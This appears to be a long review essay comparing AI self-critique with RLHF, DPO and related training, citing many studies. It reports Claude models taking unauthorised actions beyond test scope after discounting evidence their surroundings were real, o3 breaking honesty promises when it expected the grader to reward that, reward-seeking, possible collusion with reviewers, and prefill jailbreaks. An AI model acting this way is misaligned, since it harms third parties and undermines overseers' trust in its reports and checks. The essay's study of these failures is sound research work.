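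$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

When $\rho$ is above 1, the right-hand side is negative, so any word should work. Tsui found that "But" and "However" worked less well than "Wait". Petrova and Vejsiu acknowledge that the threshold is vacuous at $\rho \ge 1$, where the theory places the blind spot. Their example for "Wait" uses $\rho = 0.95$, where the theory predicts no blind spot.

The proof also treats a user's error as fixed text and the model's own error as an internal disturbance, but in Tsui's experiment both errors were fixed text and only the speaker differed. Petrova and Vejsiu report experiments on language models and image and video generators that agree with the theory, but they don't fill these gaps in the argument. Developers don't yet have a good reason to use the theory to choose correction words.

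### Reviewing in a fresh context

The practical remedy for self-attribution bias is to copy the answer into a new conversation and ask for a review there. This doesn't need a second model, although a follow-up question in the same conversation can take less compute because the system can reuse earlier work. RAIN's self-evaluation prompt quotes the text to be judged, which makes it closer to a fresh review than a follow-up question is. In the experiment on revising essays, the judge's scores diverged from human ones when judge and author saw the same history, which also supports separating the two.

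Evidence is mixed on whether a fresh context helps a model find more errors. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to produce 30 pieces of work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. Precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, recall is the share of planted errors found, and F1 combines the two.

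| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, given only the finished work | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, given the work and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

A fresh review clearly beat a second review in the same session ($p = 0.004$), but it had no clear advantage over a single review in the same session ($p = 0.26$). An earlier version of the paper had claimed that advantage, but Song later excluded one of the three single-review runs because most of its recorded findings also appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. With that run included, the difference would have been statistically significant.

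Language may also have affected the comparison, because the model reviewed in Korean in the original sessions and in English in the new ones. Even the best method found fewer than a third of the planted errors. The study supports using a new session for a second review, but it gives little reason to expect that doing so will make a poor reviewer good.

A fresh context also removes information. A reviewer of an agent's action may need to know what the user authorised, because deleting a folder could be what the user asked for or a serious mistake. One reasonable compromise is to give the reviewer the user's instructions, the proposed action and the raw evidence, but leave out the agent's arguments. It is unclear from Song's results whether this works. Scores were lower when the reviewer saw the original request as well as the work than when it saw the work alone, but the difference was not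 quite statistically significant ($p = 0.057$).

### The circularity argument

A new conversation changes what the judge reads but not the weights that produce its verdict. This leads to a more general objection to self-critique:

1. In self-critique, the writer and the judge are the same model.
2. The model's weights influence both the answers it gives and the answers it approves.
3. Training can leave a fault in those weights, such as a wrong goal or a missing value.
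4. A fault that leads the model to give a bad answer may also lead it to approve that answer.
5. Therefore, the model's approval is weak evidence that an answer is free of such faults.

Few people would dispute the first three premises, but people disagree about how often the fourth applies. For example, if training has taught a model to please its grader instead of its users, it might write a flattering answer and then approve it for the same reason. But a model that uses the same weights to write and judge an answer doesn't necessarily make the same mistake both times, since the two tasks are different and have different prompts.

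Filtering helps only if the judge accepts good answers more often than bad ones. If a fault shared by the generator and the judge makes the judge accept some kind of bad answer as readily as a good one, filtering doesn't help against those answers. The judge may still have high overall accuracy because it is excellent at rejecting other bad answers.

Repeated reviews have the same limit. If a review misses 20% of bad plans and the misses are independent, three reviews would all miss a bad plan only 0.8% of the time. But if 5% of bad plans come from a shared fault and always pass, three reviews would miss those plans and 0.8% of the rest, or about 5.8% in total. More reviews by the same model could not bring the rate below 5%.

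### Knowing a norm without following it

One reply is that a model can recognise a norm that it doesn't follow by default. In the simulated office, Claude Opus 4 leaked documents, yet in a new conversation it sometimes rated the same leak as extremely risky. Ding and colleagues' test of disguised requests showed a similar gap between recognising harm and resisting it.

This is a good reason to expect self-critique to catch some violations, and the main reason the method can work on a base model at all. A base model has read a great deal about what people consider harmful, even though nobody has trained it to avoid harm. But the reply holds only if the model's verdict reflects what it knows. A model with a goal of its own could recognise that an action was wrong and still approve it because approval served the goal. The reply also fails when the relevant norm guides neither the model's writing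 nor its judging, as might happen with a new kind of harm that the training text barely mentions.

### Lapses and aims

Another reply is that most failures are lapses, not the result of a wrong aim. A model samples its tokens from a probability distribution, so it can give an answer that it would usually reject. It can also lose track of an instruction or follow a misleading comment in a file. If the model reviews its answer, it has a good chance of catching such errors, especially in a new conversation.

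The experiments partly support this reply. Both the self-attribution bias and the blind spot can occur without the model hiding anything, and simple prompt changes reduce both. *Self-Attribution Bias* notes that the bias resembles collusion, in which a model deliberately covers for another copy of itself, although the models tested were very unlikely to be scheming. So a model's approval of its own bad action doesn't prove that it has a hidden aim.

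But lapses can also be correlated. A misleading comment that fooled the writer may fool the judge if both read it. Even if lapses are far more common than wrong aims, wrong aims could do more damage, because a capable model pursuing one may choose the moments when its errors are hardest to notice. This reply is therefore more persuasive for a writing assistant than for an agent that controls important systems, where more is at stake.

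### Making the review independent

The third reply is to separate the review of a plan from the model that made it. *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* (Herd, 2023) proposes this for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Before the agent acts, a program sends the agent's plan to new instances of a language model, with scripted prompts to describe how the plan could fail to meet its goals and what its worst side effects might be. Further instances estimate how likely those effects are, and the program averages the estimates. If the risk is too high, the agent must revise the plan or ask a person.

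Herd argues that a harmful plan would then have to get past a system of reviewers that took no part in making it. Using different models as reviewers would make it harder for them to collude. Developers might also adopt the method willingly, because a similar review can check whether a plan will work. But the goals have to include safety, because a reviewer that checks only whether a plan will work could approve a dangerous one.

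Herd recommends combining internal review with outside oversight and with training such as RLHF, and doesn't consider internal review reliable enough for an agent to run unsupervised. Language models have blind spots, and a plan could contain wording that influences its reviewers, such as a claim that the plan is very safe. An agent could also follow its stated goals while interpreting them differently from the people who wrote them.

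In the comments, one reader also argued that the reviewers' own biases and limited reasoning could lead them to approve bad plans, and that a review in language would miss tendencies the model can't put into words. Another asked whether the review would affect training. Herd replied that it should only block actions, and hoped that developers would not use reinforcement learning on the process that directs the agent. The commenter thought developers almost certainly would, because it would make agents more capable.

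Rewarding a plan only when it passes review weakens the reviewer's independence, because training then favours plans that pass, including those that pass because the reviewer is mistaken. The planner can then over-optimise for the reviewer's approval, as it can for any other score. Separating the two works best when the reviewer's verdicts aren't used to train the planner, and it fully answers the circularity argument only if the reviewer doesn't share the planner's faults. A new instance of the same model meets the first condition but may not meet the second. A different model is more likely to meet both, although two models trained on similar data may still share some faults. Using a different model is also no longer self-critique in the strict sense.

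### When agents misjudge their surroundings

An agent's early beliefs can affect every later step, so its work is harder to review fairly than a single answer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. They discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and continued with the task.

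Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents known by then to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The alignment problems were motivated reasoning, which favours a convenient conclusion, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

These two problems need different remedies. A reviewer with a fresh context might catch motivated reasoning more easily, because it has no stake in finishing the task and hasn't already argued that the setting is fake. It could still accept the agent's conclusion if it read only the agent's summary, so it would need to see the evidence. It would also need permission to doubt the prompt. If it were also told that everything was simulated, it would start with the same false belief as the agent.

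A fresh context is less likely to help with a model's willingness to do harm to complete a task. If that priority comes from the weights, a new instance may share it, as expected from the circularity argument. The two problems can also reinforce each other, since a model that puts too much priority on finishing has more reason to conclude that nothing real is at stake.

A separate incident shows that this kind of failure can happen without a false belief about internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of its test in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. Testers from the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access. In all five incidents, the models ran without the security safeguards of Anthropic's general releases, so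 these results don't show how often the models would fail in ordinary use.

Anthropic's search for further cases was a large experiment in having a model review its own family's work. An automated first stage looked for signs of internet access in about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. That is encouraging, but four cases are too few to measure the reviewer's accuracy. A reviewer that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. Claude might also miss the same kind of evidence that the models had discounted. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to its transcripts and staff for a separate investigation, which can look for errors that Claude would share with the models it reviewed.

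## How self-critique compares with RLHF-style training

Self-critique and RLHF-style training can be used to target the same distribution of answers, so it should be possible to run both on one model and see which gets closer to what people want. Tests often compare an inference-time method only with the same model without it, or with other inference-time methods, so they can't show whether training would have done better.

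### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison should start both methods from the same model. RLHF usually begins with supervised finetuning on good answers, and if only the trained model gets that stage, the comparison can't separate the effect of those answers from the effect of the reward. Comparisons of URIAL with tuned models have this problem, because the tuned models learned from far more examples than the three URIAL uses.

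A comparison of the two methods should use the same source of judgement for both. If the RLHF-style training uses people's labels and the inference-time search uses the model's own verdicts, a difference in the results could come from the judge instead of the method.

The comparison should also give both methods the same compute. A search may write 15 or 20 answers for each one it returns, and a trained model could use the same budget to write several answers and pick the best. If only the frozen model can generate extra answers, the test partly measures the benefit of having more answers to choose from.

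The test also has to measure helpfulness, since a model can score as harmless by refusing every request. A held-out judge should score the results to reveal any over-optimisation.

### RAIN against RLHF and RLAIF

Li and colleagues compared RAIN with RLHF and RLAIF on LLaMA 30B, using the HH questions. They ran the supervised finetuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning themselves. Finetuning made the trained models safer, and reinforcement learning made them safer still. RAIN raised the harmlessness rate from 82.2% to 97.0%, and they call its effectiveness "comparable, if not superior" to that of RLHF and RLAIF.

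RAIN scored 97.0% for harmlessness, so no method could beat it by more than three points. A trained model that gave harmful answers 0.5% of the time would give one-sixth as many as RAIN but lead by only 2.5 points. Two methods can therefore have similar scores even when one gives several times as many harmful answers as the other.

Li and colleagues started every method from LLaMA 30B, but the comparison is only partly controlled in other respects. RLHF used human labels while RAIN used the model's own verdicts, so the two differ in the source of the judgments as well as the method. RLAIF is a closer match because its labels also come from a model. RAIN took more than four times as long per answer, and the trained models were not given extra samples. Li and colleagues report only one learning rate for each training stage, so the trained models might have done better with more tuning.

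The largest gap in the evidence concerns helpfulness. Li and colleagues compared RAIN's helpfulness with that of ordinary generation, but they compared RAIN with RLHF and RLAIF only on harmlessness. Their experiment suggests that a large base model judging itself can become about as harmless as the same model after one research team's RLHF, but it doesn't show which of the two would be the better assistant.

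### Test-Time Preference Optimization against DPO

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled comparison in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*. Their method, TPO, combines best-of-N with revision. A frozen model writes the answers and critiques, but a separate reward model scores the answers.

1. Draw five answers to the user's question and have the reward model score them.
2. Show the frozen model the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, and ask it to explain why one beat the other.
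3. Ask the frozen model to turn that explanation into suggestions for improvement.
4. Have it write five new answers that follow the suggestions, and score those too.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the best and worst answers so far, then return the highest-scoring answer of all.

With two rounds of revision, TPO generates 15 answers to each question. In one example, a user asks how to find water in the desert. The model criticizes the worst answer for oversimplifying and praises the best for describing several methods. It then suggests adding more examples and the limits of each method, and the next answer includes both.

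Both methods started from a version of Llama 3.1 70B that had undergone supervised finetuning but no preference training. For the trained baseline, the team drew five answers to each training prompt, used the same reward model as in self-critique to pick the best and worst, and ran DPO on those pairs. The main difference is therefore whether the reward model's preferences enter the weights or the prompt.

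| Model | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | XSTest | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.8 | 16.8 | 44.1 | 87.8 | 61.8 |
| With DPO | 32.3 | 23.1 | 50.4 | 89.8 | 63.4 |
| With TPO, 15 answers | 33.0 | 40.5 | 69.7 | 90.4 | 71.2 |
| With TPO, 120 answers | 37.8 | 55.7 | 77.5 | 89.6 | 71.8 |
| Meta's Instruct version | 36.9 | 34.9 | 59.0 | 88.7 | 66.4 |

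AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge language model rates the tested model's answers above those of a reference model. XSTest measures whether a model refuses unsafe requests and complies with safe ones that look similar.

TPO beat DPO on every test, but much of its raw lead on AlpacaEval 2 probably came from writing longer answers. That lead is 17.4 points in the raw score and only 0.7 after adjusting for the judge's preference for long answers. The Arena-Hard score has no such adjustment, so length may also explain part of TPO's 19-point lead there. The gain of nearly eight points in mathematics is more convincing because those answers are right or wrong. On XSTest, the only safety test in the table, the two are about level.

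The team also reported average reward scores on HH questions. They computed these with the reward model that guided TPO in the table, so TPO should raise the scores even if the answers got no better. But they also ran TPO with a second reward model and used the first, now held out, to score the answers. TPO's answers averaged 0.1, compared with −2.8 for DPO's. So TPO's advantage doesn't come only from fitting the reward model used for scoring, although both reward models could overrate long answers.

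The comparison does not control for compute. The DPO model answered once, while TPO drew 15 answers and wrote critiques. A fairer baseline would give the DPO model 15 draws and the same reward model. Applying TPO to Meta's Instruct version, which had already had extensive preference training, provides partial evidence. With TPO, Instruct scored 69.5 on Arena-Hard and 71.6 in mathematics, almost the same as the less trained model with TPO, but it was six points ahead on AlpacaEval 2 after adjusting for length. In this experiment, TPO's search made up for most of what preference training had added on two of the three tests.

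Comparing TPO with best-of-N sampling helps separate the contribution of the critiques from that of the reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, TPO with 15 answers beat best-of-30 in 65.2% of comparisons and best-of-60 in 57.5%, so revising helped more than drawing extra answers. Li, Hu and colleagues also tried revising the best answer without showing the model a worst one. This helped the less trained model, though less than TPO did, and added little for models that already had preference training.

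In TPO, the reward model makes every choice between answers, so the method is still not self-alignment. It also doesn't start from a base model, and it needs a model that can act on criticism. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the reward scores fell with each round.

### A limit on harm, applied by search or by training

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) compares search with training on helpfulness and harmlessness together. Its method, LARA, uses two external judges, one to give each answer a helpfulness score $r$ and the other to give it a harm score $c$. The aim is to make answers as helpful as possible while keeping average harm at or below a limit $\tau$.

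The method turns the limit into a price. It ranks answers by

$$r_\lambda = r - \lambda c,$$

where $\lambda$ is the amount of helpfulness worth giving up to reduce harm by one unit. Suppose that a bold answer has $r=3$ and $c=2$, while a cautious one has $r=2$ and $c=-1$. With $\lambda=0$ the bold answer wins by 3 to 2, and with $\lambda=0.6$ the cautious one wins by 2.6 to 1.8. Average harm can only fall as the price rises, so a binary search quickly finds the lowest price that meets the limit. The researchers set it with 2,000 prompts and 20 answers to each, then used best-of-20 to answer new prompts.

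Best-of-20 selection cannot meet some harm limits, however large the penalty weight. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average harm score was about −3.5 with no penalty. Meeting a limit of −4 required a penalty weight of 0.6, and a limit of −4.5 required 17.4, while no weight was enough to reach −5. This is the coverage problem again, because a selector can't return a safer answer than the safest of the 20.

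The researchers finetuned Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B on instructions and started every method from the resulting models. The trained baselines were Safe-RLHF, which trains toward the same limit with reinforcement learning, and SafeDPO, which does so without reinforcement learning. Two 7-billion-parameter models that had not guided the search scored answers to 1,024 test prompts, and GPT-4o-mini scored them separately.

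For Llama, Safe-RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, both with the 7-billion-parameter scorers and with GPT-4o-mini. The best inference-time method was best-of-20 with LARA's penalty on harm. The 7-billion-parameter scorers rated it more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. GPT-4o-mini rated it roughly level with SafeDPO, and rated the finetuned models above the inference-time methods overall. GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed with the size of the harm penalty, perhaps because they tend not to separate helpfulness from harmlessness.

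The three methods that applied the reward to each token during generation did worse. According to the 7-billion-parameter scorers, all three were less helpful than the starting model but more harmless. Two of them used judges poorly suited to unfinished text, which is also a problem for RAIN.

Safe-RLHF won even though each of its competitor's answers was the best of 20. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can move the distribution of answers further from the frozen model if the gain in reward outweighs the penalty. By the bound given earlier, best-of-20 can move it no more than about 2.0 in KL divergence. The researchers did not test this explanation, and the result comes from models with only 3 billion parameters.

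### What the comparisons leave out

Other recent work does not compare search with training. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, find points where a frozen model's next-token prediction is uncertain. At those points they insert a token chosen using a reward model's gradients, generate several continuations, and keep the one the reward model scores highest. Their main experiment compares this method with six other inference-time methods but no finetuned baseline.

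The frozen model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to refuse harmful requests, so the results show what steering can add to training. Each attack supplied the first words of a harmful answer and let the model continue. The attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time with ordinary generation, 34.3% with best-of-64 and 26.2% with steering. Refusals of harmless requests also fell, from 6.0% to 3.6%, so the steered model didn't become safer merely by refusing more requests of every kind.

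The three head-to-head comparisons differ in how far they meet the conditions for a fair test.

| | RAIN and RLHF or RLAIF | TPO and DPO | LARA and Safe-RLHF or SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | LLaMA 30B, a base model | Llama 3.1 70B after supervised finetuning | Two 3B models after supervised finetuning |
| Judge guiding the search | The model itself | A reward model, also used for DPO | Separate models for helpfulness and harm |
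| Work per answer, compared with the trained model | About 4 times the time | 15 answers and two rounds of critique | 20 answers |
| What the test measured | Harmlessness | Preference, refusals, mathematics | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
| Outcome | About level | TPO ahead, by little after adjusting for length | Safe-RLHF ahead; SafeDPO about level |

Of the methods compared here, only RAIN has a model judge its own answers, and its test is the weakest. Better-controlled comparisons show that search can match DPO-style training when a separate reward model judges the answers. This result may not hold for self-critique, because the gains from search depend on how good the judge is, and many models judge their own answers poorly.

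Power sampling is the closest parallel to self-critique among methods that use no outside judge, although it doesn't ask the model to assess anything. It nearly matched reinforcement learning in the first reasoning tests but fell behind on newer models.

### When training pays for itself

Training costs a lot once, while search adds a cost to every answer. Let an ordinary answer cost 1 unit, a searched answer $k$ units and training $T$ units. After $n$ answers, search has cost $kn$ in total and training has cost $T+n$. The two are equal when

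$$n = \frac{T}{k-1}.$$

RAIN's search takes roughly four times as much compute per answer as ordinary generation. At that ratio, the extra compute for search matches the compute for training after $T/3$ answers, where $T$ is the number of ordinary answers that would take as much compute as training. If $T$ is 1,000,000, the break-even point is about 333,000 answers.

| Answers given | Total cost of search | Total cost of training and ordinary answers |
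|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 400,000 | 1,100,000 |
| 333,333 | 1,333,332 | 1,333,333 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 40,000,000 | 11,000,000 |

A service that gives 10,000 answers a day would pass the break-even point in 34 days, but a specialist tool with 100 users might never reach it. With best-of-20, training breaks even after about 53,000 answers. At RAIN's fourfold compute, if a service searched on only one question in ten, perhaps those a lightweight filter flagged as sensitive, training would break even after 3.3 million answers.

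If a developer has to pay for training again each time the rules change, search is cheaper as long as the model gives fewer than 333,000 answers between changes.

Li, Hu and colleagues estimate that DPO on their 70-billion-parameter model took 72,840 petaFLOPs (a petaFLOP is $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations) and that TPO takes about 9.3 per question. At that rate, TPO has used as much computation as the DPO run after about 7,800 questions, which a busy service could answer in an hour. The number is slightly higher if one subtracts the computation an ordinary answer would have taken. Li, Hu and colleagues present their estimates as a large advantage for TPO because one question takes less than 0.01% as much computation as training. The ratio is nearer 0.013%, and it compares a single question with training that the developer does only once.

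These calculations count only computation and assume that the two methods give equally good answers, which the experiments don't establish. RLHF also needs people to label answers, and Li and colleagues point out that it involves managing four large models at once: the one in training, its frozen starting point, the reward model and a model that estimates future reward. RAIN needs no more memory than ordinary generation. But a search that uses a reward model also requires training that model, so the saving is greatest when the frozen model evaluates its own answers.

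### Changing the rules

Inference-time methods let developers quickly change what counts as a good answer. With RAIN, a developer rewrites the question in the self-evaluation prompt. With LARA, the developer sets a new limit on harm and recalculates the penalty for harm; 10,000 of these recalculations took about two minutes. Making such a change with RLHF may require new labels, a new reward model and another training run.

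Changing the prompt does not always change behaviour quickly, however, because a judge may keep applying its old definition of safety, as Alloula's team found. Methods with a reward model are less flexible than RAIN, because they need a new reward model for any goal the existing one never learned. But a trained assistant can also take new rules in its prompt, so the practical difference in flexibility is smaller than a comparison with retraining suggests.

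### Seeing the reasons

TPO's critiques and suggestions are in plain language, so a developer can read why the model revised an answer. The effects of RLHF are harder to read because they are spread across billions of weights. RAIN records which branches scored badly, but its multiple-choice verdicts don't include reasons.

A readable critique may not be what caused a revision, though. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model's written reasoning often doesn't correspond closely to what it finally does. Someone checking a critique should therefore test whether changing it changes the next answer.

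### Who can switch the safeguard off

Search and critique run in software around the model. On a hosted service, the company controls that software and users can't skip it. But if the company publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without that software and get its unfiltered answers. If the frozen model is a base model, it hasn't been trained to refuse.

Training puts the safeguard in the weights, so every copy of the model has it. Further finetuning can weaken it, and Lin and Zhang's attack got past it more than half the time just by writing the first few words of the answer. Their steering method made that attack less successful, but a person running the model on their own computer could leave the steering out. Even an imperfect trained safeguard therefore gives open-weight models some protection that self-critique can't.

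The same separation lets a company running a hosted service tighten the checks for risky requests and relax them elsewhere. It also creates a new risk, because a software update that accidentally bypasses the critique would expose the unaligned model, and answers to ordinary questions might look no different.

### Delay

How long a user waits depends on how much of the work can happen at once. Best-of-20 can draw all its answers in parallel, so with enough hardware it adds little delay. TPO's two rounds have to run in sequence. The model writes its first answers, then in each round writes a critique, suggestions and new answers, for a total of seven stages. RAIN's search is also largely sequential, but it can display each piece of text once it is fixed, while a revision method can't display anything until it has chosen the final answer.

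### Side effects of training

Training can change more than the behaviour it rewards. This can help, as when practice at being truthful in one field carries over to others. But a model may also learn to work out what its grader scores highly and aim for that. Højmark's team call this reward-seeking, using "grader" for any process that scores the model's output.

Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A simple game-playing program that steers a boat in circles to collect points is hacking its reward without any concept of reward. A language model that refrains from faking test results because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it. It behaves exactly as the developer wanted, so developers can't use ordinary tests to distinguish it from an honest model.

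To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader by finetuning two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other the preferences are reversed. Any difference in the copies' behaviour shows how much the grader's supposed wishes influence the model compared with the leadership's. The researchers used finetuning because a capable model might disbelieve claims placed in its prompt or recognise a test.

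They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The model could finish one task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
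| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version could be very honest, but only when it expected honesty to score well. The same trend appeared in 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, so it wasn't simply becoming more responsive to whatever it had read.

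Training that rewards cheating has a stronger effect. After other researchers trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests, its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Reward-seeking may depend on how much reinforcement learning a model has had, or on what kind.

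Variety in the training tasks may be one reason models learn to guess what the grader wants. Suppose that a trick specific to one task raises the reward there by 1, while guessing what the grader wants raises it by 0.1 on every task. Training on that task alone favours the trick. Across 20 tasks, the trick adds an average of only 0.05 and guessing still adds 0.1, so training favours guessing. *Physics of RL* develops this idea in a mathematical toy model, where enough variety makes reward-seeking prevail even when it starts out very rare. If the toy model is right, the variety that makes a language model broadly capable could also make it more inclined to please its graders.

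Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Such measurements could help test arguments like the one about variety, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

This evidence applies only indirectly to RLHF. The o3 run trained capabilities, and the Olmo test concerned rewards for checkable answers, whereas RLHF scores answers with a model of human preferences. The same effect could occur under RLHF because a reward model is also a grader, but neither experiment measured how strongly RLHF or DPO produces it.

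### Whether frozen weights avoid these effects

Using self-critique on a base model involves no reward-based training, so it doesn't push the weights towards reward-seeking. The search may still pick answers that exploit the judge's mistakes, but this affects only the answers it returns, because the model stays the same from one question to the next.

A frozen model that has already been through reinforcement learning keeps whatever dispositions that training gave it. If someone had frozen the late version of o3 and added a critique step, the model would still have been disposed to break promises when it believed its grader rewarded doing so. Self-critique would at best have caught some of the resulting outputs.

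Self-critique at inference time might also give a reward-seeking model a new grader to satisfy. Højmark's team count a monitor in everyday use as a grader, and they suggest that a model may think about graders more in settings that resemble its training. A loop that scores an answer and prompts the model for a better one resembles training more than an ordinary conversation does. A reward-seeking model could then write what it expects to score well, even when the user needs something else. No experiment discussed here has tested this.

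Reward-seeking also complicates the comparison between training and search. A trained model may do well on a safety test because it detects that it is being graded, then behave differently when it detects no grading. A high harmlessness score would then overstate what training had achieved. There is no sign that this affected the small or older models in the head-to-head comparisons, but it is a reason for caution when repeating them on current models.

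Anyone who chooses self-critique to avoid the side effects of training therefore needs to know how the developer trained the frozen model. The method used on o3 could help them find out, but it requires finetuning two copies of the model. A customer who has access to the model only through a company's service would usually have to rely on the developer to do this.

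## Using self-critique and training together

A developer can use both methods. Training can make a model better at judging and correcting its own answers, and self-critique can produce better answers for a model to train on.

### How RLHF affects moral self-correction

Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, asked whether models trained with RLHF avoid biased answers when told to. The team, at Anthropic, trained models of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, and saved versions of each after 50 to 1,000 steps of RLHF. The models answered questions under three conditions:

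- the question alone
- the question with an instruction to give an unbiased answer that doesn't rely on stereotypes
- the question and the instruction, with the model reasoning in writing about how to avoid bias before it answered.

On BBQ, the test of social stereotypes, a bias score of 0 means no bias and a score of 1 means every answer fits a stereotype. After 800 steps of RLHF, the instruction lowered the largest model's score by about 43%. The instruction and written reasoning together lowered it by about 84%.

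Ganguli and colleagues conclude that this ability emerges at 22 billion parameters. BBQ alone is weak evidence for that threshold, because the smaller models' scores were already close to zero, so there was little to correct. A pronoun test is more convincing. Models filled a gap in sentences about people's jobs with "his", "her" or "their", and the researchers correlated the probability of a female pronoun with the real share of women in each job. Without an instruction, the correlation was about 0.6 at every model size, and the instruction alone lowered it only in models with at least 22 billion parameters. The threshold is specific to those models, since Liu's group later found good self-correction in a safety-trained model with 3.8 billion parameters.

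A third test showed that the effect of an instruction can change direction as training continues. In the prompt, a law professor asks whether to admit a student to a class, and the researchers varied only the student's race. With the instruction to be fair, the largest model was 15 percentage points less likely to admit Black students than white students after 50 steps of RLHF. It treated the two groups equally at about 600 steps, and by 1,000 steps it was 10 points more likely to admit Black students. When the model also reasoned in writing, it treated the groups equally at about 200 steps and then began to favour Black students. Ganguli and colleagues note that favouring Black students may be justified in some settings. But the researchers had asked in the prompt for recommendations that took no account of race, so by that standard the model over-corrected.

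Every model in the study had at least 50 steps of RLHF. On BBQ, more RLHF lowered bias in all three conditions, most of all when the model had the instruction without written reasoning. Success in an RLHF-trained model is therefore poor evidence that a base model could do the same. The pronoun test is a partial exception, since 50 steps were enough there and further training made no clear difference.

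### Deliberative alignment

Ganguli's team put the instruction in the prompt. Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, instead trains a model to reason about written safety rules that are no longer in its prompt. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes a version in which one model teaches another.

1. Collect harmful and harmless requests, and attach the written rules for each type of request.
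2. Have a reasoning model, the teacher, work through the rules in writing and then answer.
3. Use a reward model to discard bad examples.
4. Remove the rules, and finetune the student model to produce the teacher's reasoning and answer from the request alone.
5. In many cases, continue with reinforcement learning.

The student no longer has to read a long policy before every answer and is less likely to miss the relevant rule among many.

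Pathmanathan and Huang trained six student models with up to 14 billion parameters, using seven teachers, and found that unsafe behaviour persisted after training. When they sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many of the requests that had produced an unsafe answer got a safe one more than half the time. The samples therefore often included a safe answer that a selector could have chosen.

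Using the model's own confidence to choose among the eight answers worked poorly. The table shows how each selection rule changed the success rate of attacks, compared with drawing one answer. DAN, WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT are sets of harmful requests, many of them disguised.

| Answer picked | DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | +1.5% | −0.3% | +2.6% |
| Lowest perplexity (the text the model finds most predictable) | +26.2% | +31.8% | +8.0% |
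| Highest self-certainty | +46.2% | +75.5% | +87.2% |
| Least like the student before this training | −28.2% | −31.3% | −35.4% |

The last rule compares the student's activations at the end of an answer with those of the same student before deliberative alignment. Activations were more similar for unsafe answers than for safe ones, so the rule picks the answer whose activations are least similar. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe answers come from behaviour the student had before the training. The similarity fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. The rule lowered scores by 7.6% on school mathematics and 11.4% on a general knowledge test. It reduced successful attacks even after reinforcement learning, so that stage had not removed the unsafe behaviour.

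These results give direct evidence that a selector based on probability can make a model less safe, as the section on power sampling suggested it might. They don't measure how safe OpenAI's own models are, because the students were small models that learned from other open models.

### Training a model to recover

*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses reasoning models' own mistakes to train them to recover after they have begun to reason towards a harmful answer. While the model works on training prompts, a separate guard model labels its reasoning token by token. If the guard finds two unsafe tokens in a row, the system stores the reasoning up to and including the first unsafe token. It later makes the model continue from the stored text. The model earns a reward of 1 for a safe answer to a harmful request or a real answer to a harmless one, and 0 otherwise. The store discards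 its oldest entries, so the model practises on recent mistakes.

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. The middle column is the same reinforcement learning algorithm without the stored mistakes.

| Test | Original model | Reinforcement learning alone | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, attacks resisted | 56.0% | 82.8% | 95.1% |
| Fortress, attacks resisted | 48.9% | 62.7% | 77.2% |
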